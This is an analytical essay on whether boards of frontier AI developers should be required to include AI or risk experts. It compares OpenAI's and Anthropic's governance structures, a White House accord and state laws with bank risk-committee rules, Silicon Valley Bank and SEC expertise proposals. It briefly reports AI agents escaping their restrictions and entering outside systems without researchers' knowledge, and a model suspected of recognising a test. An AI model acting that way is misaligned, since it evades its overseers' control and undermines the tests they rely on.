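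Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had said that an existing director would give up a company seat, but it instead recruited Christiano, who is also a non-voting observer, which appears to satisfy the condition several weeks early without anyone losing a seat. The Delaware terms also give the Foundation access to the company's employees and the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

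Accounts differ on who can remove a company director. Transformer reported that the Foundation would have the sole power to appoint and remove directors. In an update soon after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain said that the right to appoint is exclusive but the right to remove is not. If the campaign is correct, investors could in some circumstances remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement. This matters less for Kolter and Christiano because they sit on the board of the Foundation, which has no stockholders to vote them out.

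Management does not appear to have picked Christiano for agreeable views. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. When he joined the Foundation, he estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4% within a year and 15% within three. He said these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

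He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

The terms described here define what the committee can do and where its chair sits, but they do not require its members to know anything about AI. If Kolter and Christiano resigned, the Foundation could replace them with people who have no AI expertise. OpenAI chose well-qualified members voluntarily, so a binding expertise requirement would mainly affect who replaces them when they leave.

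### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trust has up to five members, none with a financial stake in the company, and holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The share of directors it elected was to grow in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, until it reached a majority.

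The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. Anthropic chose the first five itself and said it had looked for experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The five were Christiano; Jason Matheny, the head of the policy research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who both ran global health charities; and Zach Robinson, who ran a group of charities in the effective altruism movement.

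Matheny left within months. Christiano, the trust's only alignment researcher, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. The trust appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, in June 2025. In January 2026 it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had helped lead a state working group on frontier AI policy.

The trust's first choices for Anthropic's board were Kreps in 2024 and Hastings in 2025. Both have built and run large technology companies, but neither had worked in AI safety. There is a reasonable case for choosing them. Anthropic already has many people who understand safety research, including Amodei, its chief executive, and the events of 2023 at OpenAI suggest that a board needs members who have handled a difficult chief executive before. But Anthropic's safety researchers work for Amodei, so an outside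 director who wants to check his judgment about a model has to find the expertise somewhere else.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, let the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the company's trust their decision, the underlying report on the model's capabilities and any feedback on that report. This would have left both bodies better informed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, but it gave neither a veto. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

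Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trustees cannot halt a release. They can only change who is on the board, which takes longer and is difficult to do over a single model. A large enough majority of stockholders can alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision because the arrangement was experimental, but the trust's independence therefore depends on stockholders choosing not to use it.

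### The White House Accord

Six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists them as Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the new name, although the term usually means AI far more capable than any human.

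The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describe in much the same way.

1. The company monitors its models during training and after deployment, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also has to stop them from hacking or getting into technical systems in ways nobody intended.
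2. An internal team checks whether the controls and monitoring work, and makes sure that somebody corrects any fault.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system. It receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and is responsible for seeing that the company fixes the problems they find.

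In the earlier example, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and a tester suspects that the model recognised the test. Under the Accord, the internal team could look into her memo, and the outside evaluator could repeat the test in a more realistic setting. Both would report to the committee, so her concern could reach it without going through the executive in charge of the launch. This would provide much of the unedited information that critics of expertise requirements want boards to have instead.

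Expert reports do not help much if they conflict. For example, the internal team might find no sign that the model recognised the test, while the outside evaluator thinks it probably did. The committee would then have to decide whose method was better, or at least what further evidence would settle the matter, in time for a launch that the rest of the company wants. Directors without technical knowledge could hire a third expert, or they might just accept the more convenient report.

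Independence is the only qualification for committee members mentioned in any of the three summaries, and ABP Live explains it as being separate from management. OpenAI's original committee would not have qualified under that standard because Altman was on it, but a committee with no AI expertise could. The companies may not need to create a new committee, since both Crowell & Moring and Business Standard write of a duty to "designate" one. Alphabet could presumably designate its audit and compliance committee. OpenAI could designate its Safety and Security Committee if the other signatories accept that it belongs to the Foundation.

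The Accord also neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, according to Business Standard. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that such cooperation between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start rather than the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

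The Accord could increase directors' legal risk, even though nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. Having a committee that receives regular reports helps directors defeat a *Caremark* claim, but the reports also create a record of what the directors knew. If an auditor reported a serious fault and the directors did nothing, a plaintiff could use that record to show that they had consciously ignored a warning.

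### What the laws and codes require

The most detailed official text on boards is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

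Signatories to the code have to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation, from operational teams up to the body that supervises management. A company can meet the oversight part of this commitment by assigning it to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Management must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code does not require any director to have knowledge of AI or of risk.

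California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly concerns disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and what internal governance practices ensure they follow it. They choose those practices themselves, and the law does not require a safety committee or an expert director.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel through which certain employees can report dangers. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports, and what it did about them, with its officers and directors. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in 2023, Murati and Sutskever might have been able to raise their safety complaints, though not their other complaints, through this channel instead of relying on screenshots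 and a disappearing email.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely resembles California's law. Both require developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and both rely on developers to describe their own governance. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring single out among the state laws for requiring safety audits. An audit would give a board an outside opinion to compare with management's, if the board receives it. Crowell & Moring also report that California enacted laws in 2026 for validating AI auditors.

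California has thus begun to address the qualifications of AI auditors before those of the directors who read their reports. That order may be sensible, because a bad audit would mislead even an expert board. The closest thing to a federal rule on directors so far is a 2025 recommendation from the Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the SEC, that companies be required to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. This would be even milder than requiring companies to disclose directors' expertise, because a company could describe its oversight without saying whether any director understood AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also includes strong corporate governance among its aims.

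### What the committees did in 2026

OpenAI's committee had several safety matters to consider in the summer and autumn of 2026. The company's AI agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge. OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models in August and again in September. It released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September. By the end of the month, according to Reuters, it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

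The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. If that is right, Kolter and his colleagues either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. Their reasons would help show whether expert directors make a difference. But by 11 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about what he thought of the company's approach to safety after them.

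His silence makes the committee hard to assess, but it is poor evidence that the committee did nothing, since a committee can do useful work in private. Outsiders could not tell whether directors had ordered a pause against management's wishes, approved one that management had proposed, or heard about it the next morning. Christiano wrote in his statement that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but a committee that does not explain its decisions gives outsiders little to verify.

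The agents escaped while OpenAI was training and testing models, so the committee's best-known power, its veto over releases, would have come too late. The committee may be able to intervene earlier, because the Delaware terms also let it require other safety measures. The Accord also covers both training and deployment. To use that authority well, a director would have to decide which experiments are too dangerous to run inside the company, often before there are any test results. That would require understanding a good deal about how training works.

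## How does the rule requiring a risk expert on bank boards work?

No current law on frontier AI requires an expert director, but American banking law has required one at large banks since 2015. The requirement comes from section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act left the details to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank and the supervisor of companies that own banks. The Fed's Regulation YY requires a risk committee with at least one designated expert.

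The law professor David Wishnick recounts in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) that Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell wanted listed companies in every industry to have risk committees, which the SEC would regulate to protect shareholders. Senator Christopher Dodd's rival bill covered only large financial institutions and aimed to protect the financial system. Congress mostly adopted Dodd's approach. When a large bank fails, depositors, other banks and the public can lose money too, so its shareholders may accept more risk than is good for everyone else. The argument for regulating the boards of frontier AI developers is similar, since a dangerous model could harm people who own no stock in the company.

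### Which banks the rule covers, and what their committees do

Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, the Fed must require a risk committee at every listed bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The Fed may also require one at smaller listed bank holding companies. The committee must oversee risk management across the whole company and include at least one risk management expert and as many independent directors as the Fed thinks appropriate.

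In 2018, Congress raised the threshold from its original $10 billion to $50 billion, in a law that also raised the general threshold for the Fed's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Regulation YY goes further than the act by covering holding companies above $50 billion whether or not their shares are listed. A similar rule for AI would cover private companies such as OpenAI, which the stock exchanges' rules do not cover.

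A company whose average assets reach $50 billion has about two years before the rule applies. If that average reaches $100 billion, the company has about a year to meet a slightly stricter version, under which the committee also oversees liquidity risk (the danger of running short of cash). A frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in two years, so a rule for AI would probably need a shorter delay.

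The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* sets out the risk committee's work at the largest companies. The committee approves and periodically reviews the company's risk policies, and oversees the systems for finding, reporting and fixing problems. It must have a written charter, have no other duties, report directly to the full board, meet at least once a quarter, and keep records of its decisions. Its chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and is not a close relative of anyone who has recently been an executive officer there.

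The company must also have a chief risk officer with experience at large, complex financial firms. This officer oversees the setting of risk limits, monitors whether the company stays within them, and tests its controls. The officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The officer must tell the committee about new risks and weaknesses in risk management, and send it reports at least quarterly. The officer's pay must not discourage an objective assessment of the company's risks.

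These reporting duties may be as useful a model for AI as the requirement to have an expert on the board. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the complaints against Altman in 2023 because Sutskever chose to share them. Under an equivalent rule, a senior safety officer at OpenAI would have had to report problems with safety reviews to directors, without needing the chief executive's permission.

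### The test for the expert

The regulation requires American holding companies to have somebody on the committee with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The act's version of this requirement omits the word "financial", so a former head of risk at an airline could meet the act's test but not the regulation's.

The Fed approved a first proposal in December 2011 and issued it on 5 January 2012, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Enhanced Prudential Standards* (2014). The proposal defined risk management expertise as an understanding of how banks manage risk and experience of doing so. The final rule of 2014 replaced this definition with a shorter test of experience that varied with the company's size. Companies with at least $50 billion in assets needed someone with experience at "large, complex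 financial firms", according to JD Supra's *Federal Reserve Finalizes U.S. and Foreign Bank Prudential Standards*. Listed companies with between $10 billion and $50 billion could choose someone with experience at "large, complex firms" of any kind.

After Congress raised the threshold in 2018, companies in the smaller group no longer needed a risk committee. The Fed reused the section that had covered them, 12 CFR 252.22, for companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. In November 2019 it added the word "financial" to that section's test for the risk expert, so the test now matches the one for larger companies in section 252.33. The looser wording still applies to some foreign banks with American operations. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still had the 2019 wording for American companies in the lower size band.

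The test also does not set a minimum number of years of experience or level of seniority, define "large" or "complex", or specify which kinds of risk the person must have managed. Someone who managed cybersecurity risk at a big insurer might qualify at a bank whose main risk is rising interest rates. The expert does not have to be the chair or, on the rule's wording, an independent director.

### Who decides whether a director qualifies

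Shareholders elect the directors, the board decides which of them sit on the risk committee, and the company judges for itself whether a member of that committee meets the test. No official has to approve the expert. Regulation YY does not require an American company to name the expert publicly or certify that it has one, although the foreign banks with the looser test must certify to the Fed every year that they have one.

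If Fed examiners inspect the company and conclude that nobody on the committee qualifies, they can demand a remedy by a set date, even if the company disagrees. A breach of any part of Regulation YY is also grounds for enforcement proceedings against the company or its directors, which can end in a fine or an order to change. The Fed cannot appoint an expert itself, because Dodd-Frank gave it no power over how banks select their directors. The regulation also does not stop a bank from operating while the expert's seat is empty.

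The Fed has rarely penalised anyone over risk committees. Wishnick counts three institutions that it has sanctioned since 2014 for problems with committee oversight of financial risk, and he attributes none of the cases to a missing expert. Citigroup had neglected its technology and data systems, and once paid $900 million to a company's bondholders by mistake. Deutsche Bank had managed its risk models badly. The Fed sanctioned UBS for failures at Credit Suisse, which UBS had taken over. Credit Suisse had lost $5.5 billion in 2021 on its dealings with a single family's investment firm, but the Fed acted only in 2023, after the Swiss authorities had rescued the bank, and it did not penalise any individual.

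The Fed may put more pressure on boards than these cases show, since most of its supervision is confidential. Examiners may have persuaded some banks to recruit an expert without outsiders knowing. But the secrecy also prevents shareholders and the public from knowing whether the Fed was satisfied with a bank's expert or never asked about the expert's qualifications.

### How much risk experience committee members have

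Risk specialists seem to be a minority on these committees. In *Are Board Risk Committees Up to the Task*, Clifford Rossi (2024) classified the backgrounds of 58 risk committee members at the ten largest American banks, using proxy statements (the documents companies send shareholders before a vote) and other public sources. A member could appear in several categories, so Rossi recorded 103 "experiences" in all. Of these, 19.4% were in managing banks' financial risks, such as bad loans, and 20.4% were in managing their other risks. About a third came from outside banking, including the military and cybersecurity, and 5% were in regulation.

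Rossi, a former bank risk executive and regulator, concluded that the committees lack the expertise to challenge management. His article appeared on the website of the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), whose members would benefit if boards wanted more risk professionals. His figures are also weaker evidence for his conclusion than they seem, because they are percentages of the members' combined experiences, not of the members themselves. The 19.4% who seem to have managed a bank's financial risks are actually 20 experiences. If each belonged to a different person, about a third of the 58 members had done this work, an average of two per committee. Most of the ten banks could then meet a rule that requires only one expert, though the totals do not show how evenly the experts were spread.

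Rossi thinks one expert is too few. He would require every committee member to have direct experience managing bank risk, with at least one specialist each in credit, operations, technology, and market and liquidity risk. The committee would then not have to depend on a single member to ask hard questions. However, Rossi would also bar former regulators from bank boards to avoid conflicts of interest, which would leave fewer people to choose from.

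The second count comes from John Olert, a former chief risk officer at the credit-rating group Fitch, and colleagues at his consulting firm. They examined the directors of the 15 largest bank holding companies in 2023 and found an average of 3.7 years of combined risk management experience, according to Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?*. They counted only people who had worked as chief risk officers, economists or credit officers, or in market risk or financial oversight. A former chief executive who had spent decades approving loans would not necessarily have counted, though a bank might reasonably consider that person experienced in managing risk.

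The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed a somewhat different test in October 2023. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets would have needed a committee member with experience managing risk at a firm "commensurate with" the bank's size, complexity and business. This would have tied the expert's experience more closely to the bank's actual risks, but would still have allowed considerable disagreement about who qualified. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

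### Silicon Valley Bank

The best-known bank to fail while subject to the rule is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had more than $200 billion in assets. It took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term, fixed-rate bonds. When the Fed raised rates in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors wanted better returns elsewhere. SVB collapsed in a bank run on 10 March 2023, costing the FDIC about $16 billion.

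SVB's own accounts showed the danger. In *Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), an article for NACD, an association of company directors, former chief risk officer James Lam noted that the bank had published an estimate of its exposure at the end of 2021. If interest rates rose by two percentage points, the economic value of its equity (roughly what its assets were worth minus what it owed) would fall by $5.7 billion. Rates rose by 4.25 points in 2022, which in simple proportion implies a loss of about $12 billion, most of the bank's $15 billion in tangible equity. A director who had managed interest-rate risk would have known to do this calculation.

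Supervisors noticed the board's weaknesses before the collapse, but not very early. In July 2021 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2021) told the directors that the company's financial condition and risk management were satisfactory. On 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation sent them a much harsher letter. They wrote that effective oversight had been hindered by the "board lacking members with relevant large financial institution risk management experience". They added that directors had not held executives accountable for fixing known problems and had not sufficiently challenged the risk information they received.

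Some of the supervisors' complaints had little to do with expertise. The risk committee had never met privately with the chief risk officer, relied heavily on the chief executive to assess that officer's performance, and received limited and inconsistent reports. The supervisors gave the board until 31 August to produce a plan that covered private meetings with the heads of risk and audit, better reporting, new criteria for recruiting directors, and training. They did not order SVB to appoint an expert by that date. SVB also had no chief risk officer for eight months of 2022, according to Lam, so the committee lacked its most important source of information during that time.

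Wishnick found that the committee's members included a former head of information technology at JPMorgan, a former managing partner of Accenture's banking practice, a former managing partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and a former under secretary of the Treasury. He describes the committee as having plenty of experts. Lam wrote that none of its members had direct risk management experience, and Olert's team found nobody at SVB with the kind of background it was looking for. These writers disagree mainly about who counts as an expert. The former JPMorgan technology head, for example, had surely managed risks at a large, complex financial firm, but not the kind that destroyed SVB.

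It is unclear whether SVB formally broke the expert rule. The supervisors' criticism of the board's experience comes close to a finding that no director met the test. But they cited section 252.33 only when criticizing the company's risk management framework as inadequate for its size, and did not accuse the company of lacking the required expert. The word "relevant" may also have mattered, since a director could have had experience that met the rule's general wording but not the supervisors' idea of what SVB needed. The Fed never brought an enforcement action against SVB or its directors, but neither that nor the board's poor oversight proves whether the bank complied.

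In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) called SVB "a textbook case of mismanagement" and found that the directors had failed to oversee senior executives and hold them accountable. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and had not acted forcefully enough. Since professional bank supervisors misjudged SVB in 2021, one more expert on the board might have misjudged it too.

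### Ignorance or a gamble?

Whether an expert would have saved SVB depends on why the bank's risk committee made its decisions in 2022. The committee met far more often than most that year, and Wishnick describes three of its decisions.

In April, SVB exceeded one of its internal limits on interest-rate risk. The committee let managers change how the limit worked instead of making them reduce the risk, and the breach disappeared. Over the year, the committee also approved the sale of hedges, contracts that would have offset some of the losses from rising rates. The sales raised short-term profits. About three months before SVB collapsed, the committee allowed it to pay $294 million to its parent company, partly so the parent could reward shareholders.

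Lam and Olert would presumably blame inexperience, and the first decision supports their view, because an experienced risk manager should recognise the trick of moving a limit after a breach. An AI developer could do the same by raising its threshold for dangerous capabilities from 10% to 15% after a model scored 12%.

Wishnick thinks the committee understood the danger and accepted it on the shareholders' behalf. When a bank is close to insolvency, its shareholders have little left to lose, so they may do best if it takes a large gamble and leaves others to cover the losses. But Wishnick also writes that the committee tolerated a culture of ignorance about financial risk, which makes a deliberate gamble harder to prove. In January 2025 the FDIC sued former SVB leaders, alleging negligence and breach of duty.

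Wishnick argues that risk managers learn their profession in companies that exist to make money for shareholders, and bring those priorities to the board. If he is right, adding an expert could even have made things worse. Regulation YY does little to change these priorities. Of the risk committee charters at the 16 largest banks it covers, ten do not mention the safety and soundness of the bank or the stability of the financial system. These banks also pay risk committee members in the same mix of cash and stock as their other directors.

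Wishnick wants the Fed to write safety and soundness into the committees' charters, and to count experience only if the person had managed risk to keep an institution sound. He also suggests that committee members could have a duty to tell supervisors about their concerns. He admits that managers might then tell the committee less, which would be a serious drawback if the main problem is a lack of information.

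AI developers could face the same problem with loyalty. A machine-learning researcher who has spent a career making models more capable might fully understand a safety test and still not want to delay a release. A rule could require the safety committee to put public safety ahead of profit, as the terms of OpenAI's restructuring require its directors to do on safety questions. SVB's example suggests that such a duty would usefully supplement an expertise requirement, but statistical studies are needed to show how often experts prevent failures.

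### Collective competence in Europe

Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, every director of a bank must have enough knowledge, skill and experience for the job, and the board as a whole must be able to understand the bank's activities and main risks. Significant banks must also have a risk committee whose members all know enough to understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy.

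The European Central Bank assesses the directors of the largest banks in the countries it supervises. It can reject a candidate or impose conditions, such as extra training, and it can remove a sitting director who is no longer suitable. It first assesses a director before or soon after they join the board, depending on national law.

An assessor applying this standard to SVB would have asked whether the directors together understood interest-rate risk, and could have objected to the next appointment if it didn't fill the gap. American supervisors asked much the same question in May 2022, but they could only tell the board to recruit better. A collective standard would make it harder for an AI developer to satisfy the law with one machine-learning specialist and nobody who understood security or risk management. The regulator would also need to know enough about AI to judge the board, whereas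 checking compliance with the American test takes little more than reading one director's résumé.

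## Why did the SEC drop its proposal on directors' cybersecurity expertise?

In March 2022 the SEC proposed a rule on directors' cybersecurity expertise that was much milder than the Fed's rule and would have covered thousands of companies in every industry. A company with a cybersecurity expert on its board would have had to name that director and describe the expertise, but no company would have had to appoint one. The SEC dropped the proposal in July 2023. Critics of an expertise requirement for AI boards can fairly point out that the SEC rejected a far weaker rule, but how much that counts against a rule for AI depends on the SEC's reasons.

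### What companies would have disclosed

The proposal was Item 407(j) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of mostly non-financial facts that companies must disclose. The SEC (2022) proposed it alongside rules on reporting cyberattacks and describing how a company manages cyber risk. Companies would have named their experts in their annual reports and proxy statements, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen. Investors could have used the information to decide whether to own the shares and how to vote. The item covered directors' expertise "if any", so a company without an expert could probably have said nothing.

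The SEC did not define cybersecurity expertise, but it offered criteria for companies to consider. JD Supra's *Proposed SEC Cybersecurity Rules* lists these as work experience in cybersecurity, a certificate or degree in it, and other relevant knowledge, skills or background. The criteria were neither exhaustive nor compulsory, so a company could have named as its expert either the former head of security at a large bank or a retired lawyer who had taken a short course.

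The proposal would also have protected the directors whom companies named as having cybersecurity expertise. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements in the documents a company files when it sells securities, and it holds experts responsible for the parts they have vouched for. Under Item 407(j), being named would not have made a director an expert in this sense. It also would not have increased that director's duties or reduced anyone else's, so in law, at least, the other directors could not have used the named director as a reason to do less.

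It is less clear how far a federal rule could protect an expert in the state courts that decide most cases about directors' duties. In 2004 a Delaware judge ruled on the buyout of Emerging Communications, a telecommunications company, at a price far below its value. He held one outside director liable, largely because the director knew enough about the industry's finances that he should have recognized the price was unfair. Several colleagues without that knowledge were not held liable.

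### The arguments for and against

The SEC (2023) received more than 150 comment letters on the full set of proposed rules. Its summary cites 11 of them for the view that a board's expertise helps investors assess how well a company can manage cyber risk. It cites 35 for the view that directors can oversee cyber risk as they do any other risk, with or without technical expertise.

The supporters included CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which said shareholders needed the information to vote on directors. Some supporters had a commercial interest, such as ISC2, which certifies security professionals and wanted the rule to count only people with accredited certificates as experts. The opponents were mostly companies, business associations, law firms and accountants, including Microsoft and the New York Stock Exchange.

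The American Bar Association argued that a company's risks keep changing, so directors need broad skills in overseeing risk and management rather than mastery of one subject. This worry is reasonable for board seats. If a board of ten reserves a seat for cybersecurity, it is hard to justify not reserving others for tax, supply chains and climate, and soon the board has few members who can judge the business as a whole.

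Several opponents predicted that disclosure would push companies to recruit cybersecurity experts, and said there were too few of them. The rule did not require companies to recruit anyone, but disclosure rules often work through this kind of pressure. The investment manager Federated Hermes asked the SEC to confirm that it did not mean to make expertise compulsory. Even NACD (2022), which supported the disclosure, wanted it phased in for smaller companies because some would need to establish the expertise before they could comply. It wanted small companies exempted altogether if the SEC dropped the protection from liability or insisted on a rigid definition of expertise.

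Other objections concerned side effects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the cost of degrees and certificates would keep people from underrepresented groups out of cybersecurity leadership. The law firm Wilson Sonsini suggested that companies might pay for an expert director with money they would otherwise spend on their defenses. Some commenters feared that foreign governments would spy on the named directors, or that hackers would try to embarrass them. Opponents also suggested other things a company could disclose, such as the outside experts its board consults, how often the board meets with the chief information security officer, and what training its directors have had.

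SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce had opposed the package from the start. She said its detailed questions about governance looked like expectations of how companies should run their cybersecurity programs. Her objection has some merit, although the SEC had long asked companies equally detailed questions about their audit committees.

### The SEC's reasons, and what it required instead

When the SEC adopted the final rules in July 2023, it said commenters had persuaded it that managers do most of the designing and running of good cybersecurity. It thought directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee that work effectively without specialist knowledge, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters". It also agreed that information about directors' expertise might not be material (important to a reasonable investor's decisions) at every company. A company that considered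 an expert director essential would probably mention it anyway. The SEC noted comments about a shortage of candidates, but did not give the shortage as a reason for dropping the proposal.

The SEC offered no evidence that generalist boards oversee cybersecurity as well as boards with an expert. It said only that generalist boards "often" oversee it effectively, which could be true even if many of them do it badly.

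The SEC did adopt Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which requires a company to describe in each annual report any processes it has for finding and managing material cyber risks, including whether it uses outside assessors. The company must also describe how the board oversees these risks, name any committee responsible, and explain how that committee learns about them. It must say which managers handle cyber risk and what relevant expertise they have, but it doesn't have to disclose directors' cyber expertise.

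Investors therefore learn about the cybersecurity expertise of managers but not of directors. This follows from the SEC's view that managers do the technical work, but it is less helpful to an investor who wants to know whether anyone on the board could tell if the managers were wrong.

Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw supported the final rules. In a statement published by the SEC, she called the disclosure of managers' expertise an important first step but said the agency should keep considering disclosure of directors' expertise too. She noted that seven senators, including Republicans and Democrats, had written in favor of it.

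The SEC has since moved toward requiring less disclosure. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants to limit disclosure to what matters financially to investors and leave governance standards to the states, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). In April 2026, five associations of banks and securities firms asked the SEC to repeal Item 106 or narrow it considerably. They argued that it gives cybersecurity a prominence no other risk has, according to freewritings.law (2026), which is much the same argument that helped defeat Item 407(j). Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), asks for the same relief for foreign companies. Commissioner Mark Uyeda also wants to simplify Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

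Item 106 was still in place in late November 2026. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) shows that the SEC had planned to propose a general trimming of disclosure rules in October, and National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* (2026) listed cybersecurity and corporate governance among the possible targets. In November the SEC published *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which would change several parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 106 or Item 407. Reform of the governance items was to come later, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The SEC is very unlikely to revive Item 407(j) under Atkins.

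### The financial expert

A similar rule for accounting has lasted for more than twenty years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Section 407 of the act required the SEC to make companies disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert and, if not, why not. The SEC now keeps this rule in Item 407 of Regulation S-K, which has the same number by coincidence. The proposed cybersecurity rule, Item 407(j), would not have required companies without an expert to explain why.

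Congress had in mind people with experience as an accountant, auditor, chief financial officer or in a similar role. The SEC's first draft, in October 2002, stayed close to this. Many companies objected that few people would qualify and that the draft would exclude some very capable investors and executives.

The final rule, issued in January 2003, still requires the expert to understand accounting principles, financial statements, internal controls and the work of an audit committee. The expert must also be able to assess how a company applies those principles to its estimates and reserves. But the SEC broadened the experience that counts. Someone who has analyzed or evaluated financial statements of comparable complexity can qualify without having prepared or audited any. So can someone who has actively supervised people who did that work, so many former chief executives qualify. The rule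 also accepts "other relevant experience". The SEC changed the title to "audit committee financial expert" and gave the person the same kind of protection from liability that it later proposed for cybersecurity experts.

The stock exchanges turned this disclosure into something close to a requirement. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have at least one audit committee member with accounting or related financial management expertise, and lets boards presume that anyone who meets the SEC's definition has it. The other members must be able to read financial statements or learn to within a reasonable time.

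WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes New Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2022) pointed out that the financial expert rule sets mandatory criteria, whereas the cybersecurity proposal only suggested some. Mandatory criteria are easier to write for accounting. American companies prepare their accounts under one main body of rules. Licensed professionals audit those accounts every year, and a company that gets them badly wrong has to correct them publicly. A regulator can ask whether a candidate understands the rules and has worked with accounts like the company's. Cybersecurity has several competing standards and many certificates of varying quality, and its specialists can spend a career on software flaws without planning a company's response to an attack.

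Even with these advantages, the SEC ended up with a definition broad enough to include people who had never done accounting work. AI safety is a younger field than cybersecurity and has no recognised license, so a definition would probably become at least as broad once companies had commented on it. Knowledge of accounting also doesn't guarantee good oversight, since an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford chaired Enron's audit committee. Later research on financial and cybersecurity experts gives a better idea of whether such directors usually help.

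The financial expert has the advantage of a defined job on the audit committee, which hires the outside auditor, hears the auditor's disagreements with management and reviews the accounts. Item 407(j) would have identified a director with cybersecurity expertise without giving that person any particular duties. Like the audit committee, the board committees promised in the White House Accord would give an expert regular work, because they have safety reports to read.

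### What other regulators chose for technology risk

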